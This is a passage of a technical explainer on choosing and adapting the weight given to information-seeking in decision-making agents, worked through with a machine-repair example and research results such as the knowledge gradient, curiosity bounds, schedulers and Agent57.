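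The butterfly result depends heavily on the choice to include the number of butterflies still alive in the agent's record of situations. Every catch therefore put the agent in a less familiar situation, and the researchers report that this was the main source of novelty. Their main ablations, which switch off one component at a time, cover the extra networks and the look-ahead but not the penalty, so they don't show how much the penalty contributes. Furutanpey and Dustdar also point out that avoiding randomness conflicts with maximising average reward when the most rewarding states are highly variable.

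### Hidden states and model parameters

Even an agent that ignores noise can learn several kinds of things. A *hidden state* is a fact about the present situation, such as which fault this machine has. A *model parameter* is a fact about how the world works in general, such as how reliable the test is.

Suppose the agent doesn't know whether its test is right 90% of the time or only 50%, and considers both equally likely. Testing the broken machine once gives it 0.082 nats about the fault. It learns nothing about the test's reliability, because a good test is as likely to read A as a useless one. Running the test instead on a machine whose fault it already knows gives it 0.102 nats about the reliability and nothing about the broken machine. An agent that counts only information about hidden states, such as the fault, will never calibrate its test this way.

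*Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* (Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues, 2019) compared the two targets in simulations of a rat in a maze. One arm always held one food pellet. The other held four pellets or none, with a probability that the rat did not know. Each experiment had 32 trials. When the probability of four pellets was 85%, the risky arm was worth 3.4 pellets on average, and a rat that sought information about parameters soon learned to prefer it. A rat that sought information only about hidden states took the single pellet every time. Its model contained no hidden state to investigate, and it avoided the risky arm because the outcome there was ambiguous, treating its own ignorance of the probability as if it were randomness it could not reduce.

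In a second task, the risky arm was good or bad at random on each trial, and a cue showed the rat which. The state-seeking rat did best, because it checked the cue before choosing. The parameter-seeking rat had nothing useful to carry over from one trial to the next. When the arm stayed good or bad for the whole experiment, both rats did better than one that explored at random. Learning parameters is therefore useful over many trials with the same rules, and learning the state within a single trial.

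A designer can also give each kind of information its own weight. *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making* fits such a model to the choices of 25 people playing a similar game, in which they could give up one apple to learn whether a risky path was currently good. The model has separate coefficients for reward, for learning the path's payoffs and for learning its current condition. It predicted the players' choices better than two basic reinforcement learning models, which supports including some drive for information but is weak evidence for these particular terms.

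Neither target is tied to reward. Schwartenbeck and colleagues note that states that don't matter for reward can become attractive for their information alone. If an agent's model represents each serial number as a hidden state, an agent that seeks information about hidden states will read them all.

### Information that can change a decision

Li and colleagues propose a stricter test in *Pragmatic Curiosity*. The information term should cover the unknown quantities that, if clarified, could change what the agent ought to do. They call these quantities symbols, and show that many established methods for choosing experiments differ mainly in which symbols they use. An engineer tuning a furnace, for example, could seek information about the whole curve of yield against temperature, the temperature that gives the best yield, or the best yield itself. Measuring the yield at a temperature already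 known to be bad improves the estimate of the curve but reveals little about which temperature is best.

Suppose fault A in the broken machine can come from a worn bearing or a loose one, and the same repair fixes both. Once the agent knows the fault is A, finding out whether the bearing is worn or loose could yield 0.693 nats of information about the state, but none about the best repair.

Flexible statistical models can obscure the need to choose which uncertainty counts. Li and colleagues prove that when a model represents an unknown function without a fixed list of parameters, a measurement gives exactly as much information about the entire function as about its value at the measured point. An engineer who rewards learning about the entire function is therefore rewarding uncertainty at each point, whether or not that point matters to the design.

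The best action is still an imperfect target, because an agent can become surer of it without gaining anything, as with a second test that could not change the choice of repair. The last candidate avoids this by measuring the expected loss from the decision itself:

risk = min over actions of E[loss]

value of an observation = risk now − E[risk after the observation]

If the loss is how far a repair's payoff falls short of 1, the first test lowers the risk from 1 to 0.2. This reduction of 0.8 is again the value of information. It is already in units of payoff, so it needs no β.

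Li and colleagues nevertheless keep a weighted information term alongside decision risk. The risk calculation covers only the next observation, so it assigns no value to an observation that is useful only in combination with later ones. The machine's second test is an example, since it has value only if the agent may keep testing. The extra term helped most in one of their monitoring tasks, where the starting belief favoured the wrong place and an agent guided by decision risk alone was slower to correct that belief.

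### What a narrow target misses

Restricting the information term to the fault stopped the agent from reading serial numbers, on the assumption that they are unrelated to the fault. Suppose instead that parts with serial numbers below 200 come from a bad batch that causes fault C, the one missing from the agent's model. In that model, serial numbers carry no information about the fault, so the agent never reads one and never collects the data that would correct the model, even after repairing a hundred machines.

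Adding "does the batch matter?" to the list of questions helps only if the agent thinks there is a real chance that it does. If the agent gives that possibility a probability of 1%, it can gain at most 0.056 nats by answering the question. At β = 1, reading a number would then score at most −0.144, so the agent would still not look. A one-step score for a single repair also leaves out the answer's value for later machines.

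Methods that subtract noise carry a related risk. Bhaskara and Wang's critic estimates the error that their particular model will be left with, which includes both true randomness and patterns the model is too simple to learn. They see this as an efficient use of limited capacity, since the agent explores where it can improve. But an agent with such a critic could treat fault C's random-looking test readings as noise when it most needs to investigate them. Burda and colleagues similarly point out that if an encoding of the screen leaves out something relevant, it also removes the reward for exploring it.

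The goal can be wrong or incomplete too. An agent that seeks only the information its current goal requires has no reason to check whether people want something else. Li and colleagues therefore treat the value of outcomes as another unknown. Their objective for such cases has one weight for learning what actions lead to and another for learning which outcomes people prefer. The agent learns these preferences by asking people to compare pairs of outcomes. In their energy-allocation task, an agent that pursued its current estimate of people's preferences did much better when its objective also gave weight to improving that estimate.

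A designer can therefore keep the main information term narrow and add a second term, with its own weight, for questions about the model and the goal. The second term also needs limits. If it covered a question as broad as "is anything in my model wrong?", it would again reward the agent for reading every serial number in the warehouse.

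## Set a fixed weight, and see why it does not carry over

Once the information term covers the right questions, the designer still has to give β a number. For a small problem, this takes only arithmetic. Suppose action a yields more information than action b but pays less. The agent prefers a when

β > (E[payoff | b] − E[payoff | a]) / (IG(a) − IG(b))

The right-hand side is the payoff given up per nat of extra information. The designer calculates this ratio for one observation that is clearly worth making and one that clearly isn't. The weight must be above the first value and below the second.

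### Finding the window

The first test on the broken machine has a payoff 0.2 lower than a blind repair and yields 0.368 nats, so the agent runs it when β is above 0.2 / 0.368 = 0.54. After one reading, a repair has an expected payoff of 0.8, while a second test has a payoff of −0.2 and yields 0.146 nats. The difference in payoff is now 1.0, so the agent repairs instead of testing again as long as β is below 6.8. Any weight between 0.54 and 6.8 makes the one-step agent test once and then repair, which is the best possible plan and has an expected payoff of 0.6.

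This procedure assumes that the designer already knows which observations are worth making. For one machine, a full planner identifies them. In a larger task, the designer can use a few cases small enough to plan exactly, or cases on which experts agree. The designer then uses the weight to extend those judgements to cases that nobody has worked out.

The designer then does a sweep, running the agent at several weights inside the window and comparing the average payoff, not the information gained, which tends to rise with β. Spacing the weights by ratio makes sense, such as 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8. Every weight inside the machine's window gives the same behaviour, so a cautious designer might pick 1.9, which is a factor of about 3.5 from either end. Most tasks, though, have many observations of differing worth, so the payoff varies within the window.

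At β = 5 the agent averages 0.60, and at β = 10 it averages 0.49 because it also runs the second test. Single episodes vary a lot, mainly because one repair in ten fails after a single test, so a sweep needs about 150 episodes at each weight before the difference between the averages is twice its standard error.

Sometimes no weight works. A sweep would have found no good value for the agent in the warehouse of serial numbers, because the problem was the choice of information to seek.

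### Payoffs on another scale

If every payoff and cost is multiplied by ten, the right repair is worth 10, the wrong one −10 and a test −2. This could be just a change of currency, and the best plan is still to test once. But the window for β now runs from 5.4 to 68. At β = 1, the first test scores −1.63 and a blind repair scores 0, so the agent repairs blind and averages 0 when it could have averaged 6.

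Changing the unit of information without converting the weight causes a smaller error of the same kind. One bit is 0.693 nats, so the original window runs from 0.38 to 4.7 in payoff per bit. If a designer copies a weight from a program that uses base-2 logarithms into one that uses natural logarithms, the information term in the agent's objective is about 30% smaller than intended.

The weight can also fail when only one payoff changes. Suppose a wrong repair wrecks the machine, so its payoff is −9 instead of −1. With β = 1, the agent still tests once and then repairs, because at 90% certainty a repair has an expected payoff of 0 and another test scores −0.054. It loses 0.2 on average, whereas it would gain 0.39 if it kept testing until one answer had two more readings in its favor than the other.

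Li and colleagues describe the weight as an exchange rate, so the designer can guard against changes in the size of the payoffs by stating β as a multiple of a reference payoff, such as the gap between a right and a wrong repair. For the original machine, that multiple has to lie between 0.27 and 3.4, and this range stays the same when all payoffs grow tenfold. The method also helps with the wrecked machine, where the gap grows from 2 to 10, so a weight of 1 becomes a weight of 5. The agent then buys the second test and refuses the third. An active inference agent needs a similar correction, because the sharpness of its preferences sets its weight.

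### One machine or ten

Rescaling does not help when the number of later decisions changes. Suppose ten machines have the same fault, and the agent repairs them one after another, learning only at the end whether the repairs worked. After a first reading of A, repairing all ten for A has an expected payoff of 8.

A second test agrees with the first 82% of the time, and the ten repairs are then worth 9.76. Otherwise the agent is back at 50%, where it can run a third test and follow the result, which is worth 7.8. The average after paying for the second test is

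0.82 × 9.76 + 0.18 × 7.8 − 0.2 = 9.2

The second test therefore gains about 1.2 after its price, or about 1.5 if the agent may go on testing as long as it likes. For a single machine it lost money. The table shows what the one-step agent does at each weight and what it earns:

| β | What the agent does | Average payoff, one machine | Average payoff, ten machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.54 | Repairs without testing | 0 | 0 |
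| 0.54 to 6.8 | Tests once | 0.60 | 7.80 |
| 6.8 to 56 | Tests until one answer leads by two readings | 0.49 | 9.27 |
| 56 to 499 | Tests until one answer leads by three readings | 0.25 | 9.22 |

No single weight is best for both the one-machine job and the ten-machine job. The one-step score compares a test with the next repair and doesn't take the number of machines into account. So for any β, the agent makes the same choice about the second test in both jobs, even though the right choices differ. The right choice already changes between one machine and two, since with two the second test gains 0.05 after subtracting its price.

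Some mistakes lose more than others. With ten machines, a weight that is too high wastes a few tests, a weight from the single-machine window lowers the payoff by about 1.5, and a weight below 0.54 loses all of it. With one machine, testing to a lead of three loses more than half of the best payoff.

The best weight depends even on how the designer divides the job into actions. If the agent issues a single order that repairs all ten machines, the repair after one reading scores 8 instead of 0.8. The best window moves from 6.8–56 to 56–476, although the machines, the test and the payoffs are the same.

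### A weight that grows with the decisions remaining

A rule by Ryzhov, Powell and Frazier, the online knowledge gradient, includes the horizon in the score. It first asks how much an observation is expected to improve the best available option:

KG(a) = E[best expected payoff after observing] − best expected payoff now

It then multiplies this improvement by the number of decisions that can still use it:

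score(a) = E[payoff | a] + (decisions left after this one) × KG(a)

On the last decision the multiplier is zero, and the agent takes the best option. For an agent that runs forever and discounts the future by γ, the multiplier is γ / (1 − γ), which is 9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99. Under this rule, the agent chooses as if it would learn nothing more after this observation and then stick with whatever looked best.

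The improvement is already in units of payoff, so there is no β to set. For comparison, the first test's information is worth 2.2 per nat with one machine to repair and 22 with ten. *Optimal Learning*, an online overview of the field, states that the original knowledge gradient has no tunable parameters. It adds that rules based on upper confidence bounds do need tuning, and that tuning is harder than it looks.

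The rule still gets the second test wrong. That test has value only if the agent may keep testing, and the rule leaves out later tests. The knowledge gradient is therefore zero, and multiplying it by ten doesn't change that. Together, the two tests would raise the expected payoff of the ten repairs from 8 to 9.44, at a cost of 0.4.

Frazier and Powell, in *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information*, describe the general pattern. When an agent has to pick the best of several options, a further measurement can be worth more than the one before, although people often assume it is worth less. This happens because one measurement may be too little to change the choice when several together would be enough. So an agent with many identical-looking options and a limited budget often does better to ignore some of them completely than to measure all of them equally.

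The rule can make worse mistakes in bandit problems. Edwards, Fearnhead and Glazebrook (2016), in *On the Identification and Mitigation of Weaknesses in the Knowledge Gradient Policy*, studied it on bandits with several kinds of random payoff and found that it tends to choose dominated options, which are worse than some alternative for both immediate payoff and learning. This does not happen when payoffs are normally distributed. They propose variants that avoid the error. One uses the knowledge gradient to approximate the Gittins index, a score that gives the optimal choice in certain bandit problems. When options are correlated, so that trying one reveals something about others, the original rule needs more computation than its competitors and does not appear to perform better.

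### What people do with one choice left

People also put more weight on information when they have more choices ahead. In *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma* (Wilson, Geana and colleagues, 2014), participants played short games with two slot machines, one of which paid more on average. Each game began with four instructed plays, which showed the participant either two results from each machine or one from one and three from the other. The participant then had either one free choice or six.

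A participant with six free choices can try the less familiar machine and return to the other if it pays poorly, while a participant with only one has no later choice in which to use what they learn. Only the first free choice gives a fair comparison, because after it people in the longer games have mostly played the machine that looks better and so know more about it. That makes it hard to separate the effect of reward on their choices from the effect of information.

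In the longer games, participants chose the less familiar machine about half the time even when its average so far was 8 points lower. This 8-point difference directly measures the weight, as the number of points given up for the more informative choice. For 25 of the 30 people analysed, it was larger when they had six choices to make than when they had one. Participants' choices also became more random in the longer games. An optimal player would also give information more weight in longer games, but people seemed to value it even more.

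Krueger, Wilson and Cohen (2017), in *Strategies for exploration in the domain of losses*, repeated the experiment with a version in which the machines took points away. The horizon had the same effect for gains and losses. In the loss version, however, the 34 people analysed also favoured the more uncertain machine regardless of how many choices remained. Krueger and colleagues therefore distinguish information seeking, which grows with the horizon because the information has more uses, from uncertainty seeking, which values the uncertain option for itself. A one-step agent with a fixed β seems closer to uncertainty seeking, because it will give up as much reward for a nat of information on its last decision as on its first.

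### A lower bound on curiosity

It would be convenient to have a formula that says how large β must be. In *Curiosity is Knowledge*, Li and colleagues prove that an agent learns the truth and limits its regret if its weight never falls below a certain level. Their agent picks the action that maximises β × IG − E[h], where h is its own estimate of an outcome's regret and is never negative. Their *sufficient curiosity* condition is

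β ≥ min over actions of E[h] / IG

This means that at least one available action scores zero or more, so the value of its information covers its expected regret.

The theorem about learning applies to an agent that considers a discrete set of hypotheses, one of which is true. Let w be the total probability that it gives to the false ones, H₀ the entropy of its starting belief, and β_max the largest weight it uses. Besides sufficient curiosity, the theorem requires H₀ to be finite. It also requires *distinguishability*: for each action the agent takes, the expected h must be higher under the false hypotheses than under the true one, by an average margin of at least A. The expected value of w then falls to ε or less after

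T = β_max × H₀ / (A × ε)

steps. With a starting entropy of 0.693 nats, a weight of 1, a margin of 0.5 and a target of 5%, that is 28 steps. Doubling the weight doubles it to 56.

The proof first bounds total expected regret. Since some action scores at least zero, the action the agent chooses does too, so its expected regret is at most β times its information gain. Over the whole run, the agent can expect to gain at most the H₀ of information it lacked at the start, so its total expected regret is at most β_max × H₀. Distinguishability then turns this bound into a limit on false beliefs. While w is large, the agent expects at least A × w more regret than it would if it knew the truth, so w can't stay large for many steps without total expected regret exceeding the bound.

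A companion theorem covers the search for the best value of an unknown smooth function. The agent models the function with a *Gaussian process*, which gives a prediction and an uncertainty at every point. With probability at least 1 − δ, its total regret after T steps is at most

β_max × ρ + L × (√ζ + √(2/π)) × √(C × T × ρ) + ΣB

Here ρ is the most information that T measurements could yield, and L limits how sharply regret changes with the outcome. B is the largest error in h at each step, ζ depends on T and δ, and C depends on the sensor noise. The term with β_max comes from the same budget argument. The middle term accounts for the gap between predicted and true values, and the last term sums the errors in h.

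Li and colleagues call this bounded cumulative regret, but the bound grows with T. Regret per step goes to zero if the available information grows slowly, the weight stays limited and the errors in h shrink to zero. An error that stays at 0.1 adds 0.1 to the bound at every step.

### Problems with the bound

The required weight changes with the agent's belief. Information gain shrinks as the agent learns, so the required weight rises unless expected regret shrinks just as fast. A fixed β that is large enough at the start can therefore be too small later. Setting it high enough for the whole run weakens the guarantees, because β_max appears in both bounds.

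Li and colleagues' advice on adjusting the weight, β, reflects this difficulty. After the learning theorem, they suggest raising β when uncertainty is high or the expected information gain is small. After the regret theorem, they suggest starting with a high β and lowering it as the agent becomes more confident. Late in a run, the agent is confident and the expected gain is small, so the first suggestion would raise β and the second would lower it.

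The proof also establishes slightly less than the theorem states. The theorem concerns the agent's belief at step T, whereas the proof bounds the average of w over all T steps. This shows that the error reaches the target at some step, but not necessarily the last.

The theorem relies heavily on distinguishability, which is a stricter condition than its name suggests. It compares how much regret the agent would expect under each hypothesis, not what it would observe. Two hypotheses can therefore predict completely different readings and still have a margin of zero, in which case the theorem guarantees nothing. The margin also can't be positive for every hypothesis that might be true, because the agent's expected regret is an average over its hypotheses, and at least one of them must be at or above that average. Whether the guarantee applies therefore depends on which hypothesis is true, which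 is what the agent is trying to find out.

### The bound on the broken machine

The broken machine shows what the condition asks for in practice. The best outcome is a payoff of 1, so a test, which pays −0.2, counts as a regret of 1.2. The right repair has a regret of 0 and the wrong one a regret of 2. By the example's convention repairs yield no information, so the test always has the lowest ratio:

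| Belief in A | Expected regret of a test | Information gain (nats) | Required β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 | 0.368 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 0.146 | 8.2 |
| 98.8% | 1.2 | 0.021 | 57 |

A weight of β = 3.3 is within the range that gives the best behaviour. But after one reading the condition requires a weight of 8.2, and the agent takes the unprofitable second test at any weight above 6.8. Fixing β at 8.2 to satisfy the condition at both beliefs would therefore lower the expected payoff from 0.6 to 0.49.

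If the weight rose to meet the condition at every step, the agent would never repair the machine. The condition ensures that a test scores at least zero, but a repair scores slightly below zero at any β because it yields no information and always carries some expected regret.

The theorem would not guarantee that this agent learns the fault, either. A test costs the same whichever fault the machine has, so the margin A is zero and the number of steps in the theorem is infinite. But three matching readings in a row are enough to make the agent 99.9% confident of the fault.

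The required weight also depends on where the designer puts the zero point of regret. Adding 1 to h for every outcome lowers all the scores equally, so it doesn't change any choice, but it raises the weight required for the first test from 3.3 to 6.0.

The machine lies outside the theorems' setting, in which an agent keeps choosing queries and observing the results, and no action ends the task, so these calculations do not refute the theorems. Counting what a repair reveals would lower the requirement at 50% to 1.4, although the one-step agent would then repair without testing. The example does show that a designer cannot use the bound to set the weight for a task that ends in a commitment. Li and colleagues say that the guarantees may be conservative, that tight or adaptive schedules for β remain an open problem, and that the results can degrade when the agent's model is wrong or the world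 changes.

### What the sweeps found

Li and colleagues tried different weights in four settings, averaging over five runs in each. Two are small simulations built to match the theorems. In one, an agent has to identify which of six hidden states it is in. One of its four actions gives clearly different readings in different states, and the other three give almost the same reading in every state. They compared β = 2, 0.8 and 0.05, and found that the agent learned the state consistently only when the weight was large enough. A better starting belief made learning faster. But when they changed the costs so that the distinguishability margin was negative, learning stalled even at β = 2, which is consistent with the view that curiosity alone doesn't ensure learning.

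In the other simulation, the agent searched 200 positions for the highest point of a wavy curve, with the weight set to 0.3, 1, 3 or 6. Among sufficient weights, smaller ones gave less regret, and large ones sent the agent to informative but poor positions. When the researchers distorted h at a fixed weight of 1, regret rose more the longer the distortion lasted. They calculated h from the true height of the peak, which an agent in a real search would not know.

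In a more realistic test, an agent placed energy resources in a simulated power grid, choosing 40 quantities to balance four outcomes, including cost and resilience. The researchers gave the agent the true preferences over outcomes and tried weights of β = 0.1, 1 and 10. Regret levelled off only when the weight was large enough, and increasing it further led to more regret before the levelling off. In a separate comparison at β = 1, an agent that overvalued supply to priority areas by a fixed amount kept accumulating regret at a roughly constant rate. Changing the weight on learning about the grid would not correct such an error, because the error is in the agent's goal.

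The remaining test is the most relevant to carrying a weight from one task to another. An agent measures a drifting chemical plume and tries not to overload its sensor. It has to locate the source, estimate the wind, or work out which of six possible sources are active. A measurement reveals less about the unknown quantity with each task in this list, and Li and colleagues found that the agent needed a larger β to compensate. Too large a β made its estimates worse again.

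The same thing happens if the machine's test is right only 75% of the time. One test is still worth running, since it raises the expected payoff by 0.5, more than the 0.2 deducted for running it. But it yields only 0.131 nats of information, so the window for β moves to between 1.5 and 7.1, and an agent with β = 1 repairs without testing. A less reliable test can therefore require a higher weight, even though its results are worth less.

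Li and colleagues base their practical advice from the plume tests more on the sweep than on the theorems. They recommend starting with a moderate weight and raising it only if the information term is consistently small. The designer should stop raising it, or lower it, once a further increase no longer reduces the estimation error. The designer can measure that error directly in a simulation, where the true source is known, but needs a separate set of cases with known answers in the field.

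## Let a controller adjust the weight

The best fixed weight changes with the payoffs, the quality of the test and the number of decisions left. A controller recalculates the weight, β, while the agent runs to try to track some of these changes. It bases this calculation on inputs such as the agent's beliefs, past results or the time elapsed, so it can respond only to changes that affect those inputs.

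### Two parts and two limits

The revised version of *Pragmatic Curiosity* builds its governor like an engineer's control loop. Li and colleagues multiply two parts together and keep the product between two limits:

β = clip(feedforward × feedback, β_min, β_max)

feedforward = the ρ-quantile of E[h] / IG over the informative actions

feedback = k × clip((U − U*) / (U₀ − U*), 0, 1)

(Very small constants, which prevent division by zero, are left out here.)

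The feedforward part estimates how much weight information needs to offset expected regret. For every action that yields some information, the agent divides the expected regret, E[h], by the information gain. It then takes a high quantile of these ratios, by default the 75th percentile (ρ = 0.75). At that weight, information would offset the expected regret of at least three quarters of the informative actions. The sufficient-curiosity condition in Li and colleagues' theorem requires this for only one action.

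The feedback part lowers the weight as the agent learns. U is the agent's current uncertainty about the quantity that matters, U₀ is its uncertainty at the start, and U* is the level at which the designer considers the learning finished. The fraction starts at 1 and falls to 0 when U reaches U*. The gain k sets the overall strength of curiosity.

On the broken machine, the test is the only informative action, so the quantile has no effect. The test's regret is again 1.2. With a gain of 1 and a target of zero, the scheduler gives these values:

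| Belief in A | Feedforward | Feedback | β | Test scores | Repair scores | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 | 1.00 | 3.3 | 1.00 | 0 | Test |
| 90% | 8.2 | 0.47 | 3.8 | 0.36 | 0.80 | Repair |

The going rate more than doubles after the first reading. The feedback part offsets most of this increase, and the agent tests once and then repairs, which is the best plan. If all payoffs are ten times larger, β becomes 33 and then 38, and the agent behaves the same way. A fixed weight of 1 would have made it repair without testing first.

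The scheduler also works when a wrong repair wrecks the machine, for a payoff of −9. After one reading, repairing scores 0 and testing again still scores 0.36, so the agent tests until one answer leads by two readings. This is again the best plan, and the scheduler reaches it without any change to its settings.

### What cancels out

The scheduler does less well when the quality of the test changes. With only one informative action, the feedforward part is the test's regret divided by its information gain, and the score multiplies it by the information gain again. The gain cancels, which leaves

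score of a test = −0.2 + 1.2 × feedback

This formula doesn't depend on how accurate the test is, so the agent tests until it is about 81.5% sure, whether each test provides a lot of information or almost none.

If the test is right only 75% of the time, the agent therefore tests until one answer leads by two readings, and its total averages 0.16. A fixed weight of 1.9 would have led it to test once and average 0.3. If the test is right 55% of the time, the agent needs a lead of eight readings, which takes 53 tests on average. Those tests subtract more than 10 from the total, and the repair adds at most 1.

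The upper limit prevents this last failure. Li and colleagues kept β between 0.001 and 10 in their experiments. At β = 10, the 55% test scores −0.15, and the agent makes a blind repair instead. But the limit is fixed in payoff per nat, so it doesn't scale with the payoffs. If every payoff were 20 times larger, the original test would need a weight of about 11, and the limit would stop the agent from running it.

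With several informative actions, the cancellation is only partial, but the weight depends on which actions are on the list. Adding three of the 55% tests to the original one moves the quantile to a useless test, which raises β to its upper limit of 10. The agent never runs the useless tests, but it now runs the good test a second time and averages 0.49 when it could have averaged 0.6.

### Eight measurements to find a leak

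Li and colleagues tested the scheduler on three simulated monitoring tasks. In each, an agent could take eight sensor readings from 400 possible positions before someone had to act on its belief. They ran every method 20 times with matched random seeds.

In the localisation task, the agent has to find the source of a release well enough to choose one of 25 dispatch sites, and its starting belief favours the wrong region. The dispatch task is similar, but errors matter more in some places than others. In the leak-repair task, a crew can fix two of six suspected leaks. The two real leaks are weak, and the agent initially gives each a low probability, but missing them does the most damage.

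The agent's score for a reading is β times its information gain plus the reduction it is expected to bring in decision risk. The table gives the average risk remaining over the eight readings, so lower is better:

| Method | Localisation | Dispatch | Leak repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | 0.0072 | 0.0360 | 16.4 |
| Fixed weight, β = 5 | 0.0133 | 0.0432 | 14.9 |
| Information gain only | 0.0133 | 0.0432 | 24.5 |
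| Risk reduction only (β = 0) | 0.0118 | 0.0357 | 15.6 |
| Random readings | 0.0245 | 0.0522 | 35.0 |

The scheduler clearly did best on localisation and matched pure risk reduction on dispatch. On leak repair, fixed curiosity had the lowest average risk. Li and colleagues attribute this to the need to keep exploring unlikely but damaging leaks through all eight readings. But the difference is small compared with the variation between runs and could easily be due to chance.

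The fixed weight of 5 was a weak baseline in the first two tasks. Average risk there was only about 0.05 or less even with random readings, so information gain dominated and the results were the same as for an agent that seeks only information. A separate sweep of fixed weights (0, 0.1, 1, 5 and 10) gives a fairer comparison. The best weight was 0.1 for localisation, 0 for dispatch and 5 for leak repair. The best fixed weight beat the scheduler slightly on dispatch and by more on leak repair. For localisation, Li and colleagues report only that the worst fixed weight did 81% worse than the best. If the worst was one of those that matched pure information-seeking, the best scored about 0.0073, almost the same as the scheduler.

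The scheduler may therefore spare a designer from finding the right weight for each task. In the sweep, 12 of 27 scheduler settings (44%) came within 5% of the best scheduler result for their task, while 3 of 15 fixed weights (20%) came within 5% of the best fixed-weight result. Each method was compared only with itself, so a setting could count as good without beating the other method. The three fixed weights that passed were the best ones for their tasks, and no others came close enough to count.

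The nonzero fixed weights also covered a wider range, varying by a factor of 100, while the gain varied by a factor of 4 within each task. The researchers had already raised the gain's range for leak repair because they judged that this task needed more curiosity, and the main experiment used a gain of 4 there and 1 elsewhere. Choosing the wrong quantile raised the risk by less than 3% in every task, but choosing the wrong gain raised it by 11% to 68%, so much of the difficulty of choosing β had become the difficulty of choosing the gain.

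### Searching for new kinds of target

In a second set of experiments, the agent had to find rare items of many kinds. It began with examples of only one or two kinds, and a discovery counted for less if it resembled earlier ones. The gain stayed at 1 for all three searches, with 20 runs of each.

One search covered 1,040 molecules, of which 132 were active against a drug target. After 50 assays, the agent with the scheduler had found active molecules in an average of 9.75 new chemical families. An agent that sought only information found them in 7.4, and one that sought only coverage found them in 2.0 because it mostly stayed within the family it knew. Information-directed sampling, a rival method that scores actions by a ratio, found more active molecules than the agent with the scheduler (21.3 against 15.0), but in fewer new families (7.95).

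Another search was for 30 high-temperature superconductors among 672 materials. The scheduler's agent found 9.6 outside the starting group in 50 measurements, compared with 8.2 for coverage alone and 2.4 for information alone. The runs varied so much that its lead over each competing method on the main measure was not statistically reliable. The last search was for cable defects worth acting on. The agent found 11.9 in 30 inspections, compared with 10.0 for coverage alone and 9.8 for information alone.

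These results support combining the two aims, and the same gain worked in all three searches, which covered chemistry, materials and images. But none of the searches included an agent with a fixed weight, so the results don't show that adjusting the weight helped.

### Lowering the weight on a timetable

The simplest governor is a decay schedule, which starts with a high weight and lowers it over time. Three common forms are

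linear: β_t = max(β₀ − d × t, β_min)

exponential: β_t = max(β₀ × g^t, β_min)

cosine: β_t = β₀ × max(f, ½ × (1 + cos(πt / T)))

where t is the current step, T the total number of steps, and d, g and f are constants. *DataMaster* (2026), a system for automated AI research, offers the first two as alternatives to its usual schedule, with g = 0.99 by default. The exponential form falls faster at first but takes longer to reach its floor. *CURIO* (2026) uses the cosine form for a curiosity bonus in training, with a floor above zero so that the bonus never disappears.

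A decay schedule depends only on elapsed time, so it relies on the designer knowing roughly how long the learning will take and on the agent not needing to start again. But an agent that repairs a series of machines, each with a new fault, has to start learning again with each one. If its weight β starts at 1 and shrinks by 1% at each step with no floor, the agent tests the first 31 machines and repairs every later one without testing, because β has fallen below 0.54. Decay suits facts that stay learned, such as the test's reliability, but not hidden states that are new each time, such as a machine's fault.

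Training a model on one fixed set of problems fits the assumption better. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, trained a small language model on mathematics with a bonus for answers that the model itself found improbable. They capped the bonus at a fraction of the task reward, so novelty could not turn the penalty for a wrong answer into a reward. The table gives the model's average score on four sets of mathematics problems under each schedule:

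| Schedule for the bonus | Average score |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.2 |
| Constant | 48.2 |
| Linear decay | 48.7 |
| Cosine decay | 49.7 |
| High at first, then an abrupt cut | 50.6 |

A constant bonus did not raise the average. Dai and colleagues conclude that the model needs strong exploration early and that the gentler schedules weaken it too soon. *ICPO* (2025) also found that every decaying schedule it tried beat a constant weight, but it favours raising the weight gradually before lowering it. Both papers used bonuses based on the model's own confidence, not on information gain, so their schedules may not suit a one-step score like the one for the machine.

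### Choosing a weight by results

A controller can also try several weights and keep those that bring the most reward. The best-known example is Agent57 (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020), an agent built to play 57 Atari video games. Its predecessor, Never Give Up, learned a family of policies, each with a different weight on novelty, and trained them all equally. This wasted effort, because some games need much more exploration than others.

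Agent57 has 32 policies, each with its own novelty weight and its own discount on future rewards. Before each game, a bandit algorithm chooses one and receives the final game score as its reward. The score excludes the novelty bonus, so a policy with a high novelty weight is chosen more often only if it earns more points. Old scores become misleading as the agent improves, so the algorithm considers only the last 160 games. During training, it picks a policy at random half the time.

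Agent57 was the first system of its kind to beat the standard human score on all 57 games, while Never Give Up had done so on 51. The preferred policies differed between games. In *Hero*, a high novelty weight remained best throughout, but in *Gravitar* and several others the agent began with exploratory policies and later switched to ones that sought points.

Only part of the improvement came from the controller. Badia and colleagues also learned the values of points and novelty in separate networks, and performance on ten hard games fell by more than 20% without that change. When they gave the same kind of controller to an agent with no novelty bonus, so that it chose only the discount, the number of games above human level rose from 52 to 54. For the skiing game, the important factor was a discount that valued the distant future.

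This approach assumes the agent can play many episodes, the task reward is visible at the end of each, and recent results predict the next one. It cannot help with a single broken machine. With many machines, the controller would quickly learn that β = 1 beats β = 0.1, but 160 episodes divided among several weights are too few to tell β = 1 from β = 10, which average 0.60 and 0.49.

Agent57 needed 78 billion frames of play to pass the human score on its last game. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) later addressed how to reach human level with far less experience. In 2023, other researchers used a bandit to choose among kinds of novelty bonus instead of among weights.

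### A weight for each situation

Agent57 keeps one weight for a whole game, although an agent may know some parts of its world much better than others. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, train a small network to give every situation s its own weight:

total reward = task reward + α × β(s) × surprise

The surprise is the agent's prediction error, scaled so that only above-average errors count. α is a fixed overall strength. The network adjusts β(s) so that the weighted bonus correlates as strongly as possible with the task reward the agent later collects. A penalty pulls β(s) towards 1, and limits keep it between 0.1 and 2.

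They compared the adaptive method with five fixed weights and with no bonus on five small grid-world tasks, such as finding a key to open a door, with five runs each. It learned fastest or nearly fastest in four tasks, and its results varied less between runs. In two tasks where they tracked β(s), most values had dropped to the lower limit by the end of training.

The fifth world was a large empty room with a reward only at the goal. Most attempts earned nothing, so there was usually no later reward for the bonus to correlate with, and β(s) stayed near 1. Nguyen and Nguyen describe this as graceful, since the agent then behaves as if it had a fixed weight. But the governor therefore stops adjusting the weight where rewards are rarest and exploration is hardest.

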